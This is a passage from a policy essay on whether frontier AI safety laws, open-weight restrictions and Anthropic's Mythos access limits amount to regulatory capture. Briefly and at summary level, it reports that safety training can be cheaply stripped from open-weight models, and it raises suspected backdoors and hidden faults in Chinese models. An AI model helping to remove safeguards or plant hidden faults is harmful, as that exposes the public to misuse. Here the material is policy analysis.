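Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely resembles the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this unique among the three. The audit requirement starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the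 result.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. That should keep costs down, since a developer can reuse much of its paperwork in all three. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has similar definitions.

### Europe's rules and Anthropic's proposal

The European Union's AI Act covers models trained with much less computing power. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold, and can generate language, images or video. A model can also qualify without meeting these criteria, or meet them and not qualify. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies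 that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of such a model to also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue to the Commission that its model doesn't belong in this class, and the Commission can add a model that used less compute if it does belong. Neither threshold depends on revenue.

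Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, written mainly for the U.S. federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The framework also sets out several ways for a government agency or a court to block a dangerous model.

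| Rule | Computing used in training | Money test | Main duties of a fully covered developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
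| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Much as in California, plus registration and a share of the state's costs |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Much as in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for full duties | None | Documentation, copyright policy, testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
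| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion | Tests for four dangers, outside evaluator, six-monthly risk reports, possible blocking |

SB 1047's two tests, 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, coincide if a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a training run at the EU's upper threshold would cost $10 million and one at its lower threshold would cost $100,000. These figures are rough, because real prices vary with the chips and how efficiently a developer uses them.

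### Four invented developers

The first of four hypothetical developers is a start-up with $5 million in revenue. It uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune a leading company's model for dentists, and the original model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second is a university lab that trains a small language model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and releases it under a free licence for anyone to download. The third is a well-funded challenger that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research but has $50 million in revenue. The fourth is a leading lab that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has $20 billion in revenue.

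| Rule | Start-up | University lab | Challenger | Leading lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Nothing | Nothing | Full duties | Full duties |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Short report, incident reports, honest statements, whistleblower protection | Full duties |
| RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Short report, incident reports, honest statements | Full duties |
| SB 315 | Nothing | Nothing | As under SB 53 | Full duties, with audit |
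| EU AI Act's model rules | Nothing | Copyright policy, training-data summary | Full duties | Full duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Nothing | Nothing | Full duties | Full duties |

The start-up avoids these rules because it used very little computing of its own. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing the developer itself has used. In the EU, according to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The start-up used 0.005 percent. Even above that threshold, it would only have to document its changes. Other parts of the AI Act may still apply to it, for example if its product counts as a high-risk system. The Act also helps the start-up by requiring the company that made the original model to tell it what the model can and can't do.

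A company that adapts a much smaller model could cross the European threshold more easily. If the original model took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of that is 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $100,000 at the computing price implied by SB 1047.

The university has very few obligations, and it would have none under the EU's model rules if it kept the model in the lab. If it could afford to train a frontier model, New York's law would exempt its research. California's law has no such exemption, and neither does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The revenue test in both counts gross revenue of any kind, so a rich private university with a hospital and high tuition fees might qualify as a *large* frontier developer. This matters little while a frontier training run costs more than most universities could consider spending.

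Miller's ten-person start-up is therefore safe from these rules unless it trains a very large model of its own. The challenger matters for the capture argument because it can threaten the leaders. The three state laws require little of it, but under SB 1047, the EU's rules and Anthropic's framework, it would face much the same requirements as the leading lab.

### Amodei's answer to the critics

In August 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's policy proposals in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He said people in Silicon Valley too readily equate regulation with capture, and capture with concentrated power. He argued that a fair institution can spread power out, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. In his view, AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because the best models need so much computing.

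His main point was that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He also said the testing Anthropic had urged on the White House and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be more rigorous for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.

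He is right about the start-up and the university, and the great majority of AI developers are like them. But SB 53 doesn't completely exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. The hypothetical challenger would still have to publish its short report and disclose serious incidents, although it would face no civil penalty for failing to do either. These duties are so light that the mistake hardly affects his argument about SB 53.

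More importantly, Anthropic's own framework would cover the challenger in full. The challenger earns far less than the $500 million revenue threshold, but its research budget is over the $1 billion threshold, and passing either one is enough. The framework's computing threshold is also a tenth of California's. If testing costs $10 million a year, as assumed earlier, complying would cost the challenger 20 percent of its revenue and the leading lab 0.05 percent. So for companies like these, the framework doesn't help challengers in the way Amodei described.

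This makes sense for safety, since the challenger's model might be as dangerous as the leader's. The research test would also mostly cover companies that can afford to comply.

The same arithmetic weakens Amodei's claim that exemptions help challengers. A company with $20 billion in revenue will barely notice a $10 million expense, so sparing its rivals that expense does little to help them catch up. Delay could matter much more. If a regulator held up the leader's model for three months while a challenger released one nearly as good, the challenger could win customers. None of the state laws requires a developer to wait for approval, so these laws give challengers hardly any such advantage. Anthropic's framework might give them one if a government used its blocking power mainly on the most capable models. But the government might also block the challenger's model, because the framework would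 hold equally capable models to the same standard.

### When computing gets cheaper

A fixed computing threshold covers more developers as the price of computing falls. If the price fell to a quarter of what SB 1047 implied, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $25 million, which many more companies could afford. Those that trained one would become frontier developers under the state laws, but they would have only the light duties until their revenue passed $500 million. In Europe, a model at the systemic-risk threshold would cost only $2.5 million to train, and its developer would have the full set of duties whatever its revenue.

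Legal thresholds can be updated. The European Commission must change its threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can't make the changes itself. SB 53's $500 million threshold is not linked to inflation, unlike the dollar amounts in SB 1047 and Anthropic's framework. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, it would be worth about $370 million in today's money after a decade.

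SB 1047 had the opposite problem, because it covered a model only if training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing. If computing fell to a quarter of the price, the challenger's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover its model. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million test would have remained. This would have suited small companies, but it would also have exempted models that had become cheaper to train, even if they were as dangerous as before.

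Better training methods have a similar effect on every threshold measured in FLOP. A model trained with half the computing can fall below the threshold even if it is equally capable. Anthropic concedes that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability test might have to be added. The California legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

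This could easily favour a leader. Suppose the leading lab's better methods let it build its next model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a challenger needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ to build an equally capable one. All three state laws would require the challenger, but not the leader, to publish a report on its model. A threshold based on capability would treat the two labs alike, but it would be harder to administer, because a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until it had trained and tested it.

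### Growing past the threshold

A challenger that succeeds will eventually face the full requirements. Under SB 53, a company with $499 million in revenue one year and $501 million the next becomes a large frontier developer the following January. It must then publish a framework, provide risk summaries and give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. In Illinois, it would have 90 days before the audit requirement began.

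Critics could reasonably see this as a penalty for growth, but it is probably a small one. A $10 million cost is 2 percent of $500 million in revenue. To stay below the threshold and save that $10 million, a company growing by 30 percent a year would have to turn away $150 million in sales, which few companies would do.

Staying below a computing threshold is easier. A developer that expects its model to need slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid Europe's stricter rules by stopping training early, though the model would be slightly worse.

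SB 53's affiliate rule counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer, so a smaller developer that sold a controlling stake to a large corporation could become subject to the law's full duties without gaining any customers. A minority investment would not have this effect. The rule stops a large company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, but it also makes selling control slightly less attractive as a way to raise money.

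### Duties that reach customers

A law that binds only the largest developers can still create work for other companies. Airia, a software company, predicts that the duties in Illinois's law will "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". A developer might require its customers to report incidents quickly so that it can meet the law's 72-hour deadline. A hospital might ask all its AI suppliers for the kind of documents that the law requires only from the largest developers.

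Airia tells businesses that they need systems to produce audit-ready documents automatically, so it benefits if they expect more paperwork. The prediction of more paperwork is still plausible, but AI developers' customers have less to fear than websites did under the GDPR, because the American laws place no duty on them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers, whereas SB 1047 also put obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

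Under Europe's rules, companies that build on another developer's model receive information as well as paperwork. A start-up serving dentists, for example, will find it easier to check its own product if the original developer has to explain the model's limitations. It is unclear whether the start-up gains more from this than it loses through stricter contracts.

### Who decides what counts as compliance

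Leading companies could gain more by influencing what counts as adequate testing than by changing the thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies will naturally do much to shape that consensus. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring one probably adds less to their costs than to those of a developer without one.

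SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework. The state can penalise a company for breaking its promises, but the company has a lot of freedom over what to promise. A challenger that had just passed $500 million in revenue could write a modest framework and follow it cheaply. This freedom makes the law a weak barrier to entry and limits how much safety the public can expect from it.

Audit requirements could more easily turn the leading labs' practices into obligations for other developers. Illinois requires auditors to follow best practices and have experience with experts in frontier AI safety, and few firms qualify. The California State Assembly described AI auditors as a "nascent industry" when it considered an earlier draft of SB 53, which would have required audits from 2030. California dropped the requirement, while Illinois will begin requiring audits in 2028. If qualified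 auditors are still scarce then, their fees could be high, and they may have learned the job by working for the leading labs.

Anthropic proposes some protections against developers and evaluators becoming too close. A government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common fund could pay them. The framework would also forbid treating a developer better or worse for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and test results. That rule would prevent open favouritism, but it wouldn't remove the advantage that Carpenter predicted for companies an honest regulator already knows well.

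The technology industry influenced the RAISE Act's coverage test, though perhaps not in the way critics of safety rules would expect. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York reduced the duties after pressure from the industry. The original test would have counted the invented challenger as a large developer because it had spent over $100 million on computing. The new test doesn't, because the challenger earns too little. The changes lowered a barrier for challengers and cut the maximum penalties for everyone by 90 percent. If this was capture at all, it looks more like corrosive capture.

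### What complying costs

There are few published estimates of what these laws cost a frontier developer. The statutes contain none, and Amodei gave no figure when he argued that the burden falls on the leading developers. The duties the laws impose give some idea of the cost.

Complying with SB 53 should be cheap for the challenger. It has to publish seven basic facts about each new model, most of which it would announce anyway. A company that already publishes a system card (a document describing a model and its tests) can include them there. Incident reporting costs little unless an incident occurs.

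The leading lab needs more people to carry out its duties. If it employed 20 specialists to test its models and write its reports, at $500,000 each including overheads, they would cost $10 million a year. But if it would have employed 15 of them without the law, the law would add only $2.5 million. A company arguing against a bill has an obvious reason to quote the larger number.

New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the system. Each developer will pay a "pro rata" share, but the provisions don't specify what the share is proportional to. If five developers split a $5 million bill equally, each pays $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.005 percent for one that earns $20 billion. If the states divide the bill by revenue instead, both companies pay the same percentage, so the method of dividing the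 bill affects competition more than its size does.

The penalties limit how much the laws can make an unwilling company spend on compliance. A company that cared only about money would not spend $10 million to avoid a single fine of $1 million. Fines can add up over several violations, and customers might leave a company that broke a safety law. Even so, when New York cut its penalties, it reduced how much a developer that cared only about money would be willing to spend on compliance.

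The cost of training a frontier model is a much higher barrier to entry than the cost of complying with these laws, and it would remain if the states repealed them. At SB 1047's implied price, a developer must buy $100 million of computing before the state laws apply to it, and it must also pay researchers and run many experiments that fail. Compliance at $10 million would add 10 percent to that computing bill, and less than 1 percent to the invented challenger's research spending of $1.2 billion.

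Europe's lower thresholds cover cheaper models, so compliance can add proportionally more to the cost of training. A model just above 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million in computing, so a $10 million compliance programme would double the total cost. At 10²³ FLOP, even $50,000 for a lawyer and some documentation would add 50% to the cost of training. These proportions rise as computing gets cheaper, because the fees of lawyers and safety specialists don't fall with chip prices. If compliance costs are a serious barrier anywhere, it will probably be for small companies that train their own models for the European market.

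Even a small extra cost could deter a company that was already close to giving up, but an extra 1 percent will deter far fewer companies than an extra 100 percent.

It also matters whether compliance spending improves safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a law passed in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify compulsory tests. If he is wrong, even a cheap requirement would waste money.

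### What anyone has measured so far

Only two of these sets of rules were in force by December 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later.

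Claims about how the laws will affect competition are therefore still forecasts, including Amodei's prediction that thresholds will help challengers and Miller's prediction that regulation will entrench Anthropic. Researchers can identify which companies meet the thresholds, but they have had little time to see whether fewer companies train large models or whether customers move to the best-known suppliers. Early results would also call for caution, as they did with the GDPR.

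The official reports won't be enough to determine whether compliance costs keep competitors out. California's emergency office must publish summaries of safety incidents from January 2027, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2028 and 2029. The laws require these reports to cover incidents, but not what companies spent or which competitors they lost. Illinois will also publish a list of registered large frontier developers, so anyone will be able to see whether new companies join it, but the list won't show which companies decided not to train a model because of the compliance costs.

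## Restrictions on open-weight models and on access to powerful models

A compulsory test makes a small developer's model more expensive to offer, but a ban on publishing weights takes the model off the market. Open-weight models are often the cheapest available and, unlike the margarine in Stigler's example, can also be dangerous. Someone who fears their misuse and a company that wants less competition may therefore ask for the same ban.

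The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Some officials in the Trump administration had for some time wanted to keep such models out of the country. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.

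Twenty-five companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking Washington not to restrict open models. Google and OpenAI added their names within days, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

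### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it, refuse some of them access, fix a safeguard that fails, and shut the model down. It loses these abilities when it publishes the weights. Amodei made a similar argument in the reply that Anthropic published. The signers of Nvidia's letter accepted the main point, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

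Safeguards are also cheap to remove. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly through training, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, gives the report's figures as a cost of about $4,400 and a drop in the refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Only one person has to do this, because the altered model is as easy to share as the original.

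Other developers besides Zhipu have this problem. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, cites five reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published since January 2025. The reports found significant security vulnerabilities in Chinese open-weight models. Criminals also seem to use these models. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

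But the bank robber might have done the same with a closed model and a false name, or with older tools, so the case doesn't show how much harm open release adds. Defenders use open models too. Nvidia's signers argue that people protecting computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' models. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, and that outsiders are less likely to notice when they do. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open systems are not inherently less secure.

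Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years. The two sides are partly arguing about different dangers. The signers' case is much stronger for hacking than for disease, because a software company can send a fix to all its customers in a day. Whether a particular model should be open therefore depends on what it can do, and someone has to test it to find out.

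### What open weights do to prices

A start-up that downloads a model doesn't need a contract with the developer or the developer's approval. It can adapt the model, keep its data to itself and pay only for computing. Nvidia's signers say this saves small companies from training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task.

Open-weight models have put competitive pressure on closed developers. R Street cites DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as evidence that newcomers can still challenge the leaders. *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that they charge far less than foreign competitors for high-end products. By October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump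 to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

A ban on open models could let a closed developer charge more. Suppose, for illustration, that an open model costs $2 to run per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and a customer thinks a closed model's better answers are worth $3 more. The closed developer can then charge that customer at most $5. If a law removes the open model, and the customer would pay $12 rather than go without, the maximum rises to $12, unless another closed developer charges less. The gain would be the same whether or not the open model was dangerous, and unlike the dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model, the closed developer would have no compliance costs to subtract from it.

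Open weights also protect customers from losing access. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026. Businesses that had built on those models had to find alternatives, while a business running downloaded weights on its own machines could have carried on as usual. This continued access gives start-ups a good reason to prefer open weights and safety regulators a good reason to worry about them.

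Amodei conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models "would protect US AI companies from competition", but he opposed the ban, which counts against the simplest version of Sacks's accusation. He also asked for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. By his account, distillation lets Chinese labs come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. Both measures would slow down the companies that undercut Anthropic on price, so he still supports some policies that would help his company. He gives a national security reason for them, and it may well be his real one.

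His opponents have interests as well. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Andreessen's venture capital firm signed the letter too. The signatures of Google and OpenAI are harder to explain by self-interest, since both mainly sell access to closed models. But signing a letter requires little of a company, and both had held back at first.

### Duties that an open model can't meet

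A law can prohibit open release without mentioning it. Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to be able to shut it down. A closed developer can comply by turning off its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down the copies on other people's computers. If the law counts those copies, the developer can comply only by never publishing the weights. The final text of SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

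Other ordinary-sounding duties can have the same effect. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't check the identity of everyone who uses it, keep records of what they ask, or repair a dangerous fault in copies running on other people's machines.

Amodei's preferred rule is a compulsory safety test for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The rule could be neutral, but the results would depend on how much testers are allowed to change the model first. Zhipu's model refuses about 95 percent of dangerous requests as released, but almost none after testers spend $4,400 modifying it. A closed model with the same abilities could pass both versions of the test, provided its developer doesn't let customers retrain it.

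Brookings warns that rules penalising open systems would privilege closed ones, and the second version of the test would have that effect. It would still be the better test, because a criminal can spend $4,400 as easily as a tester can, so the penalty reflects a real difference in risk.

Such a rule is more suspicious if it prescribes a method instead of a result, as the Clean Air Act did with scrubbers. A law could require that nobody with a modest budget can get a model to help build a biological weapon, or it could require that the developer be able to recall every copy. An open developer could not meet the second requirement but might meet the first by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in separable modules, which might make open models safer. A legislator might still want the recall rule, because people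 keep discovering new abilities in models after release and a recall is the only remedy that covers the unexpected ones. But a company that asked for the recall rule and opposed the other would need to justify its preference.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also restrict access to a powerful model when no law requires it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was too good at hacking for general release. Under a programme described in *Project Glasswing*, the company gave the model to eleven launch partners (including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Sam Altman, the chief executive of rival developer OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing".

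Altman's accusation is relevant to regulatory capture because lawmakers who believed an exaggerated account of Mythos might pass stricter rules than the danger justified. Withholding one's own product is not itself regulatory capture, and it leaves competitors free to sell theirs.

The research group Epoch AI checked the account in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a weakness in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models about equal because of tests on an early version of Mythos Preview,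 which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding weaknesses. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

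Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. The danger could be both real and good publicity, so Altman was wrong if he meant that Anthropic had invented it, but probably right if he meant that it helped Anthropic's publicity.

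OpenAI did something similar a month after the Mythos announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), it offered a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, but only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. The ordinary GPT-5.5, with its guardrails on, was already open to the public. This suggests a better criticism than Altman's: Anthropic could have sold a guarded version of Mythos from the start.

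Anthropic answered that good enough safeguards didn't exist. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built them. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The release can be reconciled with the statement, because Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and those on Fable 5 were not very precise. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic passed questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Still, it is fair to ask why such a blunt solution would not have been enough in April.

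Soon after the general release, the White House flagged a security vulnerability. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the export controls that followed took both Fable 5 and its less guarded counterpart, Mythos 5, offline. This was awkward for a company that critics accused of exaggerating danger, because the government now considered the risk greater than Anthropic did. The release doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold the unguarded model in April, since the public never got that model.

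The table compares what each motive would lead us to expect with what Anthropic did.

| | If the reason was safety | If the reason was commercial | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Admit people who protect important software, even at competitors | Admit the best-paying customers and keep competitors out | Admitted Google and Microsoft, then about 150 organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose to an attack |
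| Duration | Keep the dangerous abilities restricted until safeguards work or attackers have them anyway | Drop the restriction when a rival offers something similar | Sold a guarded version after two months; still restricted the less guarded one in December |
| Exceptions | Vetted users, under monitoring | Customers it especially wants to keep | Vetted security teams and biologists, with 30 days of data storage for monitoring, which some existing customers could avoid |

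The scope fits the safety explanation better. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, and the number of people at risk is a sensible basis for choosing whom to protect. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic gave up little by giving them access.

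The timing of the June release fits both explanations. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to catch up, and OpenAI nearly caught up in one month. Once a competitor has a similar model on the market, withholding a model protects fewer people and also loses more sales.

The restriction that remains is more informative. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy with safeguards. Eight months after the first announcement, only vetted organisations could use the less guarded version. If Anthropic wanted publicity, it had got it by the end of April. It had also cut the price by 68 percent, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to $8 and $40, so it doesn't seem to have used scarcity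 to keep the price up. The exemption from data storage points slightly the other way, because it is easier to explain as a favour to customers than as a safety measure. It applies to eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data.

The restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic had hoped. By September, Zhipu's free model could write complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to an American developer whose findings the House committee cites. Five months is enough to repair many flaws, and Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. But a company can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only until someone else publishes it, which is why many people who care about safety want rules that bind everyone.

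### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published Bot Mutiny, their report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They studied three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot AI model. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models for serious use. Low prices were a large part of the models' appeal. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted the head of Airbnb calling Qwen "fast and cheap" the previous autumn.

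The chairmen compared Chinese open-weight models to the Huawei telephone equipment that small American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, setting a standard for tracing where models come from, and starting an American open-weight initiative. They also asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to buy their products.

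The clearest winners would be American companies that publish weights, among which Reuters names Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines. Nvidia might gain twice, because it also sells the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would face less cheap competition for federal business, but if the American initiative succeeded, they would face more of it elsewhere. A report written to benefit them would hardly have recommended subsidising free alternatives to their products. The losers would include contractors that now use Chinese models, and possibly Anysphere, whose Cursor competes with coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic.

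Separating two security worries makes the proposals easier to judge. One is that criminals will use a powerful open model to attack people. The other is that a Chinese developer has built something harmful into a model that an American agency or power company relies on.

The chairmen's most alarming evidence is that Zhipu's model is good at hacking, which matters because criminals could use it. But barring federal contractors from using the model would not stop criminals from downloading it. Amodei had made the same objection to a wider ban in July, writing that bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". If misuse were the reason for the proposed restrictions, they would depend on what a model can do and would cover American open models as well, but they depend instead on where a model comes from.

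They fit the worry about hidden faults much better. Researchers cited by the chairmen found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Senator Tom Cotton, quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, warned that backdoors may be hidden in the weights and that auditing offers "limited assurances". If he is right, it makes sense to restrict models by origin where a hidden fault would do the most damage, and the chairmen chose roughly those places.

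A company that wanted protection from Chinese competition would want a much wider ban, one that covered ordinary commercial users such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairmen criticised these companies' use of Chinese models but did not propose to outlaw it. The narrower ban might still reduce commercial use, because a company with a few federal contracts may find it simpler to drop Chinese models altogether than to run two systems. According to Reuters, the administration was considering a milder rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

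A security rule should let a model back in once evaluators can show that it is clean, whereas one that protects industry would last as long as Chinese models were cheaper. The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, but they also want "durable rules". According to Bot Mutiny, they propose a narrow waiver process. Waivers for researchers who study Chinese models, or for uses cut off from sensitive systems, would suggest a security motive, while waivers granted only where no American company sells a substitute would suggest a commercial one. Nobody can check these predictions until agencies start applying a rule.

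The Huawei comparison is weaker than the chairmen suggest. DoorDash told them that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in saying so, but even six months of work is much less than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. China also can't switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded. It could withhold better versions or charge for them, and the chairmen report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. That risk is a stronger reason to have an American alternative ready than to forbid the Chinese one.

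The chairmen were open about their economic aims. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says that the investigation also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Wanting American companies to win is capture only if those companies worked to turn the policy away from the public interest. The chairmen consulted frontier developers. But Nvidia and Meta, which stood to gain from the proposals, had publicly asked in July for more access to computing for start-ups and researchers and for no premature restrictions on open models. The chairmen came close to granting the first request but went against the second.

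## Proposals to slow development: safety measure or cartel

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, quickly agreed with him in public. Within a week, four consumers had sued all three companies and Google under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the danger is fake.

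Critics of testing rules and limits on open weights suspect large companies of using these measures to keep small ones out of the market. If the large companies slow development jointly, critics can also suspect them of agreeing to compete less with each other.

### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually by selling less to raise prices. AI companies compete largely by releasing better models, so a cartel of them could agree to improve their models less often.

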